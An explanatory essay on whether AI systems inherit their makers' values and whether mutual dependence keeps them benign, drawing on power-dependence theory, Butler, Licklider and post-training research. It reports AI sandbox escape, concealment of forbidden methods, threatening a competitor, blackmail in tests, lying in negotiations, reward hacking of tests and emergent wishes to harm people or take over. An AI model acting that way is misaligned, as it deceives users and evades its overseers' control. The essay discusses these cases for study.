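# Would AI share its makers' values, and could people and AI depend on each other?

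## What does it mean to say that people and AI will need each other?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from human writing and judgements, and they run on machines that people build, power and repair. People are also handing more of their work to these systems. Some writers conclude that AI will keep roughly human values. Others conclude that it will treat people well because it needs them. The two conclusions often appear together, but they rest on different facts, and either could be wrong even if the other is right.

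ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, is an example of the exchange. It runs on a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. In pretraining, the model made predictions on very large amounts of mostly human text, while a training procedure adjusted its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the predictions better. A model with only pretraining can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. Post-training shapes how it responds. People write example answers, rate the model's attempts, draft principles and set tasks that a computer can score, and further training adjusts the weights to favour responses that do well by these standards.

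After that the model has to run. Data centres need electricity around the clock, technicians have to replace failed chips, customers and investors pay the bills, and governments have to allow all this. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, point out that many running copies of one system may share the same weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can bring them all down, and people do much of the work of restoring them. In return people get drafts, translations, computer code and explanations, and OpenAI gets revenue. Some users also rearrange their work around the system, which makes it harder to give up.

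People supply AI with writing, ratings and electricity, and losing each would have a different effect. If everyone quit writing tonight, ChatGPT would answer tomorrow much as it did today, because what it learned is already in the weights. If the ratings stopped, the current model would keep working, but its successor might be worse. If the electricity stopped, so would the service. "AI needs people" therefore covers both what people have already contributed and what AI needs continuously, and people can withhold only the second.

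### Three claims that often travel together

An AI system's values are what it reliably favours across situations, judged by its behaviour; the word carries no claim about inner experience. Alignment is the degree to which those values include the good of people. With those two terms, the hopeful view of people and AI comes apart into three claims:

- Makers shape an AI's values.
- AI will depend on people.
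- Dependence will keep the relationship good for people.

Each of the three claims can be true when the other two are false. For example, only the claim about makers would hold for a version of the moon mine described in *Artificial Life* (Farmer and Belin, 1990). The mine comes from a NASA summer study of machines that would dig aluminium, build copies of themselves from it and catapult the rest into orbit. The study concluded that 100 metric tons of starting equipment would be enough. Suppose engineers build such a mine and program it to put the safety of any visiting astronaut first. They have shaped its values thoroughly. But the mine could maintain and multiply its machinery without human help, so dependence on people isn't what protects the astronaut.

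The same essay gives an example of one-way dependence. Steen Rasmussen and colleagues built VENUS, a simulation in which small computer programs mutate and compete for memory. Primitive programs that copied themselves emerged from partly random starting conditions, although nobody had written that behaviour in. The programs depended totally on a computer that people kept running, but this did not make them tend to be useful to those people.

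The claim that an AI would treat people well if it depended on them can be true even of an AI that never depends on anyone. A factory AI that cared only about keeping itself running, whatever its makers wanted, would honour every bargain with a town if only that town could make its spare parts. If robots learned to make the parts before the factory opened, the AI would never need the town, though it would still be true that needing the town would have made it behave decently.

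These distinctions matter because people often use evidence for one claim to support another. Data centres need electricians, which is good evidence that AI depends on people today but no evidence that an AI system would look after electricians. AI could also share its makers' values without being aligned. In Farmer and Belin's most frightening scenario, people who build self-reproducing weapons shape them very successfully and might pass on their own hostility.

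### Dependence and power

A depends on B to the extent that A would lose something it cannot replace if B stopped supplying it. Leverage is the ability to withhold something the other side needs, or to harm it. The American sociologist Richard Emerson linked the two in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He argued that power belongs to a relation, because the same person may dominate one neighbour and defer to another. He therefore objected to talk of "powerful people" that treats power as a trait like height.

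In his account, A's dependence on B rises with how much A has invested in goals that B can help or hinder, and falls with how easily A can reach those goals elsewhere. A home builder depends on a lender more if she badly wants the house, and less if there are other lenders in town. Power is the amount of resistance on B's part that A could potentially overcome, whether or not A ever tries. The principle is then one line in each direction:

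$P_{AB} = D_{BA}$ and $P_{BA} = D_{AB}$

A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, and vice versa. If A and B depend on each other equally, the relation is balanced. Otherwise, the less dependent side has a power advantage equal to the difference in dependence.

The numbers in this example are invented, because Emerson gave no scale and left how the two factors combine as an empirical question. A city depends at level 8 out of 10 on an AI system that runs its hospitals, and the system depends at level 8 on the city for power and repairs. Neither has an advantage, but each could do the other terrible harm. If both depended on each other at level 2, they would still be balanced, but either could walk away. If the system instead acquired its own solar plant and repair robots, its dependence might drop from 8 to 2 while the city's stayed at 8. The system would then have an advantage of 6 because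 the city had lost most of its leverage, even though the system was no smarter and its values hadn't changed.

Emerson thought such lopsided relations were unstable because the stronger side is tempted to use its advantage. He listed four changes that restore balance. The weaker side can care less about what it gets, or find it elsewhere. The stronger side can come to care more about what the weaker side offers, or lose its other sources of it. The city could make do with less hospital care or train more doctors. It could also offer the system something that the system values and cannot get elsewhere, or join with other cities to restrict repair robots. The weaker side may instead change its own values until complying no longer hurts, which Emerson called cost reduction. This is easier and makes the relationship feel smoother, but it doesn't restore balance, and the weaker side is just as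 exposed to the next demand.

The theory grew out of research on small groups of people, and applying it to AI takes some care. Emerson's "goals" include rewards that a party obtains without consciously seeking them, so one can treat an AI system's goals as whatever it reliably favours, without making claims about its inner life. The bigger difficulty is that people are not a single actor. If a system cannot run without a few thousand chip engineers and grid operators, it depends on those workers, and everyone else has leverage only to the extent that the workers act on their behalf.

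Two sides are mutually dependent when each would lose if the other withdrew, though not necessarily equally. In a mutualism, both sides must also be better off than they would be without each other. For people, the natural test is whether they are better off than they were before AI. If a population can no longer feed itself without AI and lives worse than it did before, and the AI also needs that population, the two are mutually dependent, but their relationship is not a mutualism.

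### The idea from 1863 to 1991

The argument from dependence is much older than the electronic computer. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter by Samuel Butler signed Cellarius (included in his *Canterbury Pieces*, 1914). Butler was a young English sheep farmer in the province who had read the *Origin of Species* closely. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life, shaped by their usefulness to people as plants and animals are shaped by natural selection. He argued that because machines were improving far faster than any animal, they would become the superior race, and people would be to them what horses and dogs are to people.

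Butler then offered the consolation that "the machines will treat us kindly", as people on the whole treat their animals, because they will need us to deliver their young, feed them, cure them and recycle their dead. He asked readers to imagine that every animal in Great Britain except man died while foreign trade was cut off. The loss of human life would be fearful, and machines would fare as badly or worse without people. His second reason for calm did not depend on need. He thought machines would be free of jealousy, avarice and ambition, which is a strange claim about values because it makes the machines better than their makers.

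The livestock comparison is weaker than it looks. A farmer who needs wool has a reason to keep a flock, but hardly any reason to spare a particular sheep. Butler had published a counterexample six months before, in a dialogue on Darwin for the same newspaper. The settlers' cats lived on quail, ate them nearly out of existence, started on the larks, and were heading for famine. A machine that could plan, unlike the cats, might conserve what it needed, but the cats' need for quail was not enough to protect the quail.

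Butler also saw that his consolation was temporary. He wrote that machines will depend entirely on people only until they have reproductive organs of their own, and that people have every interest in developing these for them. The letter ends by calling for "war to the death", with every machine destroyed. If that has become impossible, Butler added, then our servitude has already begun. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this. Two years later he told the same newspaper's readers that it was a mistake to treat machines as separate beings at all, because they are extra limbs of the human body. If that is right, people and machines are not two separate parties that could need each other. Lo and Zhao have since tested the 1863 letter's conjecture in a mathematical model, where dependence favours helpful AI only under certain conditions.

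Butler's 1863 letter grew into his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and he recorded in a later preface that it was the first part of the book he wrote. The narrator visits a country that has wrecked its own machinery, and he translates the treatise that persuaded its people to do it. The treatise repeats the letter's kind-treatment argument almost word for word, but its writer attributes the argument to other people and presents it as the danger itself. He complains that many citizens seem ready to accept domestication because the terms are comfortable. He expects each step to bring cheaper food and clothing, so people will never think it worth fighting. Their optimism is also justified only while man remains "profitable to the machines".

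The treatise argues that machines can have a reproductive system even if they need people to reproduce. Red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, but nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system, because the bee is part of it. People may play the same role for machines. A plant that needs a bee can die out without one, so this dependence gives people leverage over machines, but using it would be ruinous for people too. According to the treatise, humanity would be extinct in six weeks if it lost all its machines and all mechanical knowledge. The Erewhonians destroyed only the inventions of the previous 271 years, and the civil wars over the matter are said to have halved the population.

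Almost a century later, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider gave the idea a friendlier form in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), which begins with a fig tree and the only insect that pollinates it. The insect's larva lives and feeds inside the fig's ovary. The tree needs the insect to reproduce and the insect needs the tree for food, though neither made the other. Licklider wanted people and computers to be as closely coupled. He had tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, through tasks such as searching, calculating and plotting graphs. He thought computers could take over that work while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results.

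Licklider's partnership is looser than the one between fig and wasp, because a computer does not stop working when it loses its human partner. He described a division of labour that lasts as long as each side is better at something, and he did not expect it to last for ever. People would supply the goals "at least in the early years". He conceded that machines alone might come to dominate thinking in the distant future, and cited an estimate that they would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left perhaps five years to build the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, although he allowed that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He also noted that in some large control systems of his day, the human operators mainly handled what engineers had failed to automate, and he refused to call those systems symbiotic.

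Farmer and Belin described Licklider's interim as a sequence of stages. They wrote that computer viruses and genetically engineered organisms need people to create them but can still be alive, since many natural organisms cannot exist without others. In the next stage, people redesign artificial organisms to benefit both themselves and the organisms, much as carmakers revise a car's blueprints. Economic and political pressure then produces more capable organisms, and control over the blueprints can pass to the organisms themselves. Farmer and Belin expected artificial life to emerge fully by the mid-twenty-first century.

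They placed their hope in the early period, when people will still shape the "innate drives" of what they make, rather than in being needed, as the optimists in Butler's novel did. The network virus of autumn 1988, which they discuss for other reasons, is a reason to doubt how far that influence reaches. Its author decided what the program would do, yet it brought computing at many major universities and national laboratories to a standstill, even though it depended on those computers for every copy it made.

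## How do an AI system's makers shape its values?

The programmer of the 1988 network virus wrote out its behaviour line by line, but a language model's makers set its weights only indirectly, through training. "Makers" also covers more people than the word suggests, including someone who once argued on a web forum, a contractor who compared two answers, and a user whose chat ended up in a training file.

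### Pretraining text

Predicting text well takes more than grammar. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a short story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. They gave the opening to a pretrained-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and the model continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. To do that, a model needs some grasp of what David and Linda each want and what Linda doesn't know. At this stage it has learned how both envious and generous people behave, without reliably favouring either.

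The people who wrote the pretraining text each influence an AI system's values very little, and almost always without meaning to. The staff who assemble the text have much more influence because they can drop a source or repeat it. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that the finished assistant behaved worse when they increased the share of pretraining text that described AI systems behaving badly, and better when they added descriptions of good behaviour.

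Pretraining can also give a model value biases that nobody seems to have chosen. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared two small models, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 2 2B, before any post-training. They used 54 prompts like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked for the worst thing instead. For each prompt, they ranked 82 nouns by how likely the model was to give each one as its answer. Some of the nouns concerned agency, meaning individual goals (success, freedom), and others concerned communion, meaning relationships (love, family). When the prompt asked for the greatest thing, Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma did. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing.

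The two models differ in more than their text, so this comparison can't show which documents caused the lean, but it does show that the lean existed before any training with raters or principles. The pattern also held across the two model families. When Christian and colleagues compared their instruction-following versions, from 1 to 70 billion weights, Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap mostly widened as the models got bigger.

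### The persona selection model

A pretrained model can write as many different characters, from saints to swindlers. In post-training, developers mostly train it on conversations between a user and a character labelled the Assistant. Marks and colleagues propose that this training selects one of the many characters learned in pretraining and then refines it. They call this the persona selection model and credit earlier writers with the idea. Their rule of thumb is that training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request, in other situations too.

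A strict version treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is, following Bayes' rule:

$P(\text{character} \mid \text{answer}) \propto P(\text{answer} \mid \text{character}) \times P(\text{character})$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with a weight of 0.9 on the Assistant being a careful programmer and 0.1 on its being a saboteur. The careful programmer writes insecure code in 1 per cent of answers, and the saboteur does so in half. A single insecure answer raises the weight on the saboteur from 0.1 to 0.05 / (0.009 + 0.05), or about 0.85. Marks and colleagues think the strict version of this account is somewhat too strong, but it shows why a narrow lesson could have broad effects.

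Betley and colleagues (2025) observed an effect of this kind when they trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests. The model began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. When other researchers reworded the requests to ask openly for insecure code, training on the same code no longer had this effect. This contrast is the best evidence for the persona selection model, because the AI learned to produce the same code both times and only the implied character changed. A person who writes insecure code on request is following instructions.

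Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity inside OpenAI's GPT-4o that grew stronger in versions with this broad misbehaviour. The pattern was also active when GPT-4o read quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, and the researchers could strengthen or suppress the misbehaviour by turning the pattern up or down. Fiction about AI seems to influence models too. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, including some words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips, the stock ambition of rogue AI in takeover stories. The researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this.

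They are most unsure whether the Assistant is the only thing in the system that pursues goals. At one extreme, the underlying model might have alien aims and merely play the Assistant. At the other, it could be like a simulation engine, with no aims. In between, the model might have learned a simple mechanism that, by switching between characters, serves a goal none of them has.

In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in the user's voice that promised the model a pleasant task if a coin landed heads and a horrible one if it landed tails. The model continued the passage with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many variants, its pretrained version split about evenly between the two. Post-training had therefore changed what the model wrote even when the Assistant wasn't speaking. The Assistant's preferences may be affecting other text, or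 the cause may lie outside the Assistant. Marks and colleagues don't think observations like this one favour any of the views by much.

The theory also risks explaining too much. When a model claims that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, a mistake no mathematically able person would make, they suggest that it is trying to portray a competent Assistant and failing. That may be right, but a theory is hard to refute if it counts human-like behaviour as support and attributes odd behaviour to poor execution. They also expect the theory may fit less well as post-training grows. Their impression is that it did not get worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew a lot, but they have not measured this.

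If they are roughly right, the people who run post-training are casting directors, working mostly with characters that other people wrote.

### Example answers

Post-training usually begins with example answers, which the model learns to reproduce. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied when in post-training a model's expressed values change. They trained four pretrained models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, each on one of two popular public datasets. At regular intervals during training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. They collected five answers to each question and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 and found 92 per cent agreement.

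The models quickly took on the leanings of the dataset they were trained on. Training a Llama model on a dataset called WildChat raised its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and it reached that level within the first 9 per cent of the training steps. Training the same model on a dataset called Alpaca made it no more neutral, but raised its probability of giving a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts matched the datasets' own leanings. About 72 per cent of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, while 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive.

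Neither dataset's creators set out to teach politics. WildChat consists of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that tended to reply cautiously and neutrally, and Bhatia and colleagues think this is the likely source of the neutrality. So at least three groups shaped these answers: the users who chose what to ask, the OpenAI staff who had trained GPT-3.5 to be cautious, and whoever chose WildChat because it was useful for teaching a model to follow instructions.

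Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, found that a model can pass on its leanings through answers that contain no opinions. They prepared pairs of "teacher" models that leaned opposite ways on American survey questions, for example towards Democrats' or Republicans' answers. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from one of three ordinary test sets, on ambiguous pronouns, general knowledge and school arithmetic. Smaller "student" models learned from those answers alone. The students of the Democratic-leaning teacher ended up closer to the Democrats' survey answers than the students of the Republican-leaning one. The students differed in the same direction as their teachers for every training method, test set, demographic attribute and student model they tried.

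The researchers built these teachers to lean in opposite directions, so we can't tell from the experiment how much an ordinary model passes on. But developers often make small models cheaply by training them to copy another model's answers (distillation). Even if a developer copies only arithmetic, the new model may pick up some of the judgements of people at another company.

### Ratings and the reward model

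The next route is comparison. People read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Since nobody can rate every answer a model will ever give, developers often train a reward model, a second model that assigns each answer a score $r$. They fit the scores so that the gap between two answers predicts which one a person would pick:

$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$

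Further training then shifts the main model towards answers with high scores. In the ideal case, the new probability of answer $y$ to request $x$ is

$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$

where $\beta$ sets how hard the scores push. An answer that the old model almost never gave stays rare unless it scores very well, so whatever pretraining left behind still counts through $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The finding of Christian and colleagues is that it also gets in through $r$, because developers build the reward model out of a pretrained language model too.

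One study tested ten leading public reward models, some built on Llama and some on Gemma. Among the ten words that each model scored highest as "the greatest thing ever", the Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. An earlier comparison looked at two reward models that a single developer had trained on the same human preferences. The one built on Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variants of "Freedom".

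To rule out other explanations, the researchers trained their own reward models on the same preference data with the same settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between models built on Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. With roughly 100,000 or more, it mostly disappeared, but a gap with models built on Qwen remained. Their conclusion that preference data cannot readily overcome such biases is therefore a bit stronger than their Llama and Gemma result supports. It also rests mainly on single-word answers, although earlier work with longer answers pointed the same way.

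Raters may have even less influence over values than this suggests. Bhatia and colleagues continued training their models on two standard sets of comparisons and reported little change in expressed values. They attributed this to the comparisons, in which the preferred and rejected answers mostly took the same position on the issue and differed in length, tone or style, so raters were rarely choosing between different values.

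"Little change" understates some of their results, though. One method raised the probability of supportive answers about climate change by 0.27, more than the 0.15 they had counted as a real effect of example answers on immigration.

They then built a dataset of 9,453 requests where one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. With this dataset, the effect depended heavily on the training method. When the supportive answer was always the preferred one, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model, raised the probability of supportive answers about immigration by 0.53. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a reward model and penalises departures from the starting model, produced no change, even though the raters' preferences were the same. Engineers can therefore determine whether raters' preferences affect the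 model by choosing which pairs to show and which algorithm to run. In many public datasets the rater is itself a model, which raises the separate question of how long AI will need human feedback.

### When the people in the data disagree

The training described so far pushed models in one direction, but people disagree, and training data usually contains more of one side than the other. Liu and colleagues controlled this balance using survey questions on which two groups of Americans gave different majority answers (such as Democrats and Republicans, or people with and without a college degree). They built 11 training sets, in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. They then trained three models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, in five ways. All five began with example answers, and some added DPO, GRPO (a reward-based method), or both.

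After training, the models usually gave the majority group's answers more often than the training examples did. When 60 per cent of the example answers were Democratic, a Llama model's answers matched the Democrats' on 72 per cent of the questions where they matched either group's. When 40 per cent were Democratic, the figure was 26 per cent. Averaged over the mixtures, training amplified the majority to some degree in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, path and pair of groups.

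Part of this effect comes from always picking the model's most likely answer. A model that has learned a 60:40 split perfectly will then give the majority's answer every time. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the models' full probabilities. The effect shrank, most of all for models trained only on example answers, but it didn't disappear.

It also has limits. On questions that the training hadn't covered, the models still moved towards the larger group, but in 43 of 45 combinations they did not exaggerate its share. Having the models reason before answering brought the results close to the actual mixture. The order of the training stages also mattered. For Llama on party questions, adding DPO after training on example answers exaggerated the larger group's share by an average of about 18 percentage points, while adding DPO and then GRPO caused almost no exaggeration.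 An engineer who chooses the order for speed or test scores may also affect how much weight the model gives the smaller group's views.

### Written principles

Raters and example writers need some idea of what a good answer is, and several companies have written down their own. OpenAI's document is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called Claude's constitution. The people who influence these documents are the few employees who draft and approve them and anyone those employees choose to consult.

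A document affects a model's values only if developers use it. They can use it as a marking guide when they write and score answers, or include it in the training text so that the model learns what the Assistant is like in the same way it learns facts about the world. There is some evidence that models can learn behavior from descriptions. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although they had never trained it on examples of doing so.

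Marks and colleagues see the constitution partly as a description of a new kind of character, which post-training then draws out. If post-training selects from existing characters, a company that wants an unusual one has to write it first. Fiction offers plenty of bad role models for an AI, such as HAL 9000, but hardly any characters who are at ease with being switched off or who work alongside many copies of themselves. Anthropic has also trained models on stories about AI systems that behave admirably.

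This is an interpretation, and speaking German is a much simpler trait than good judgement. A model can learn from a document that the Assistant is honest and still misjudge what honesty requires in a case the document's writers didn't foresee.

### Rewarded tasks

For much of a model's practical training, no person judges the individual answers at all. Staff write a task and a program that scores it, for example a piece of broken software and a set of tests that the repaired version must pass. The model makes several attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. In GRPO the signal for attempt $i$ depends on how its reward compares with the rest of its group:

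$A_i = \dfrac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$

If two of eight attempts pass and score 1 while the rest score 0, each passing attempt gets a signal of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If all eight pass, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the task.

The people who write the tasks and tests have the influence, and they reward whatever passes. A trick that fools the tests therefore earns the same reward as an honest repair. The persona selection model gives a reason to worry about this, because a character who fools tests may also behave badly in other ways. Direct evidence is thinner here than for the other routes. Liu and colleagues used GRPO, but to reward opinions, and Betley and colleagues trained on examples of bad code instead of scoring the model's output.

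Users can also end up setting a model's reward. Marks and colleagues suggest that if a company rewards a model for holding people's attention, the model might learn to switch between characters until one keeps the user talking. The whole system would then pursue engagement even though no single character wanted it, and users would have shaped the system by continuing to talk.

Human characters might also matter least in rewarded tasks. Programs that started from random weights have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through reward alone, without learning from human games. Marks and colleagues think language models could likewise develop aims that belong to no human-like character, especially if companies train them for work unlike anything in human text, such as running hundreds of factories directly.

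### One value from text to behaviour

Honesty towards users shows how the routes combine. A shop might run a chatbot with a system prompt (standing instructions that the customer doesn't see) and tell it to keep those instructions private. If a customer asks what they are, the chatbot could keep the secret by replying "I don't know", which is false, or "I can't say", which is true.

Pretraining text includes many people who do each of these things. Suppose that after pretraining, the model gives the false reply with probability 0.8 and the true one with probability 0.2 (these numbers are again invented). Staff could write example answers that use the true reply, which would probably make the model favor it quickly. But suppose they overlook this case and leave it to the raters.

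A rater who sees both replies but not the system prompt can't tell that "I don't know" is a lie, and she may well prefer it because it sounds less evasive. Suppose instead that raters do know, and the reward model learns from them to score the true reply 2 points higher. By the formula above (with $\beta = 1$), the probability of the true reply then rises from 20 to about 65 per cent. If the reward model initially favoured smooth replies and ends up scoring the true reply only 1 point higher, that probability reaches about 40 per cent, and the chatbot still lies to most customers who ask.

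A written principle helps because it decides the case for everyone at once. The company can write that the Assistant may decline to answer but must not deceive, and show raters the system prompt so they can apply the rule. Marks and colleagues also recommend the true reply because rewarding "I don't know" would teach the model that the Assistant is someone who lies when it is convenient, and this could spread to conversations that don't involve system prompts.

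The chatbot now says "I can't say" every time, which is good evidence about how it handles system prompts but weaker evidence about its honesty. A Claude model that ran a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver an order in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Presumably nobody had rewarded that claim, and it more likely came from the human shopkeepers in the pretraining text. In a simulated business with instructions to maximise profit, Claude Opus 4.6 lied in negotiations to cut its costs. Perhaps its training had taught it to be honest with users but had not covered suppliers, or perhaps it had learned to be honest more generally and the instruction to make money outweighed that.

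A model could even deceive users when no character it plays is lying. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. If developers train the model to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob sincerely doesn't know about them, but the user is still misled. A test that looked only for signs of a lying character would miss this deception.

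### Influencing values and choosing them

Makers' influence on an AI system's values is about as well established as anything in this field. When researchers start with the same model and change only the example answers used to train it, its stances change. When they use the same human preferences but build the reward model from a different pretrained model, the reward model's scores change. Most of these experiments used models of 8 billion weights or fewer, and opinions on survey questions are only a small part of what a system reliably favours. However, Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues, which reports that example answers also drive safety behaviour in Google's much larger Gemini.

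Choosing a value is more demanding, because makers would have to say in advance what they want and then be able to tell that they got it. Sometimes they can come close. Liu and colleagues took 11 versions of a Llama model, ranging from solidly Republican to solidly Democratic, and found that further training on a roughly balanced set of example answers brought all of them back to the middle. With DPO, another training method, a balanced set left the models near where they had started, and the more lopsided ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach the middle. When training on example answers was followed by DPO and then GRPO, a third method, no mixture in the final stage could rebalance 4 of the 11 Llama versions, or 8 of the 11 versions of another model, OLMo.

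It is even harder to tell what values a model has ended up with, because models that give similar answers can have different training histories. Liu and colleagues compared two groups of Llama models that leaned Democratic after two stages of training. One group had leaned Democratic since the first stage, and the other had started out Republican. Neither group changed its answers much when a prompt told it to ignore the question and give the Republican answer. But when the researchers halved the changes that the last stage had made to the weights, the models that had always leaned Democratic switched their answers on 1 per cent of questions, while those that had started out Republican switched on 59 per cent. A company that downloads a finished model and gives it a questionnaire could not detect this difference.

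The similarity between models is another reason to doubt that today's values are simply the ones each company picked. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the results with about 95,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey. The models clustered more tightly than people do, at the edge of the human range or beyond it, and most were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to current alignment training, which is meant to produce stable and controllable tools. They may be right, but comparing finished models can't separate the effect of a shared aim from the effects of shared text, shared methods, or training new models on the answers of old ones.

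## Does human origin give an AI values that people can live with?

People clearly influence what AI systems value, but they may not like the result. Parents influence their children too, and some children grow up to commit fraud. Whether people can live with an AI system's values depends on how it will treat them, including those who had no part in making it, and how it will act in situations its makers never tested.

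People can live with values they don't share. Most people put up with neighbours whose politics they can't stand, as long as those neighbours keep their promises and don't break into anyone's home. People could also live with an AI system that reliably kept to limits of this kind, however odd its other opinions.

### The argument for alignment by default

The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in 2019 that giving a more intelligent machine the wrong objective would be like setting up a chess match that humanity would lose. The Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?*, an essay on where language models get their values, treats this remark as typical of the 2010s, when researchers often pictured advanced AI as a machine pursuing an objective that someone had specified. On this view, the machine would sacrifice anything people care about that its makers had left out of the objective. The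 standard example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, which might understand human values perfectly but turns everything into paperclips because its objective covers nothing else.

The essay replies that developers ended up building a different kind of machine. Its argument has four steps:

1. Language models get much of their ability from predicting human writing.
2. Human writing is full of judgements about what is fair, honest, cruel or rude, and a model can't predict it well without learning how people make those judgements.
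3. Post-training mostly selects among ways of behaving that the model has already learned, so it doesn't have to create values from nothing.
4. A model built this way will therefore tend to be partly aligned, unless something pushes it elsewhere.

ChatGPT could learn what a promise is, for example, without anyone writing a definition for it. In the stories, letters and arguments it learned from, people get blamed for breaking promises, and those who offer excuses are admitting that there was a rule to break. To predict the next line of such a quarrel, a model has to learn that rule.

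The essay concludes only that makers don't have to specify human values from scratch, the part of the problem that once looked hopeless. It accepts that four older fears about AI are still plausible: that it will seek resources and protect itself, that it will exploit the letter of its instructions, that it will learn a goal that matches the intended one only during training, and that it will behave well only until it is strong enough not to.

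The move from the second step to the fourth is the doubtful part, because a model can know how people judge things without caring about those judgments. The essay raises this objection too, noting that being able to play a saint as well as a villain doesn't make an actor a saint. It answers that the actor has at least learned what a saint is like, and post-training can build on that. This is a real advantage over a machine without that knowledge. But a detailed understanding of honesty can also help a model deceive people, so which character the model takes on still depends on post-training.

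The evidence the essay cites supports its early steps better than its conclusion. In March 2026 a research group compared how well pretrained-only models and their post-trained versions predicted thousands of decisions that people had made in strategic games. In games with several rounds, where players can reward or punish each other for earlier moves, the pretrained-only models were the better predictors by a ratio of nearly 10 to 1. In games with a single round, the post-trained models did better. So pretraining seems to teach a wide range of human behaviour, which post-training then narrows. But that range includes revenge, and a model that predicts revenge well isn't necessarily trustworthy.

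A 2024 study that the essay also cites found that later training only superficially suppresses what a model learned in pretraining, and that models tend to revert when the later training signals disappear. The essay treats this as evidence that what models inherit from people is deeply rooted. The finding also means that a chatbot's politeness, which comes from later training, is easier to remove than what it learned in pretraining.

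The essay usefully names two results that would count against it. The first would be that no prompt makes pretrained models behave more like people. The second would be that developers could align a system trained without any human language, demonstrations or feedback as easily as a language model. These results would test whether human text helps with alignment, but not whether it helps enough.

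### Inheriting the bad with the good

The essay concedes that models "inherit all of us", not only the best of humanity. Its main example is Mythos, which Anthropic described in April 2026 and which the essay calls the company's most aligned model at the time. In tests, Mythos broke out of a restricted environment and posted its method on obscure public websites. It attacked another model that had rejected its work. In rare cases it reached an answer by a forbidden method, then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection. In a simulated business, it gained the kind of leverage Emerson described. It made a competitor dependent on its supplies and then threatened to cut them off to control prices.

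The essay interprets all this as the conduct of a desperate professional rather than an alien mind. Some evidence supports that reading. Anthropic researchers found patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that appear in situations a person would find emotional. When they strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model blackmailed more often in a test. The researchers traced these patterns to pretraining. If they are right, the model learned some of its misconduct, as well as its manners, from human text.

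The essay treats this as fairly reassuring because people already know how to deal with human failings. Managers can give clearer instructions, check work more carefully and reward staff who admit they finished only half the job. Those remedies should help, but they work on people partly because an employee is one person who gets tired and can lose his job. A model with the same weakness may be running in thousands of copies. Human motives also don't mean the harm will be small, since people with ordinary motives have done most of the terrible things in history.

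### What orthogonality does and doesn't imply

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the best-known reason to doubt that intelligent machines will be kind. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Written out, this is a claim about which minds are possible:

$\forall i\ \forall g\ \exists m:\ \text{intelligence}(m) = i\ \text{ and }\ \text{goal}(m) = g$

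For nearly every level of intelligence $i$ and goal $g$, there could be a mind $m$ that has both. Alignment by default is a claim about something else, the probability of a goal given how the makers trained the system:

$P(g \mid \text{training on human text})$

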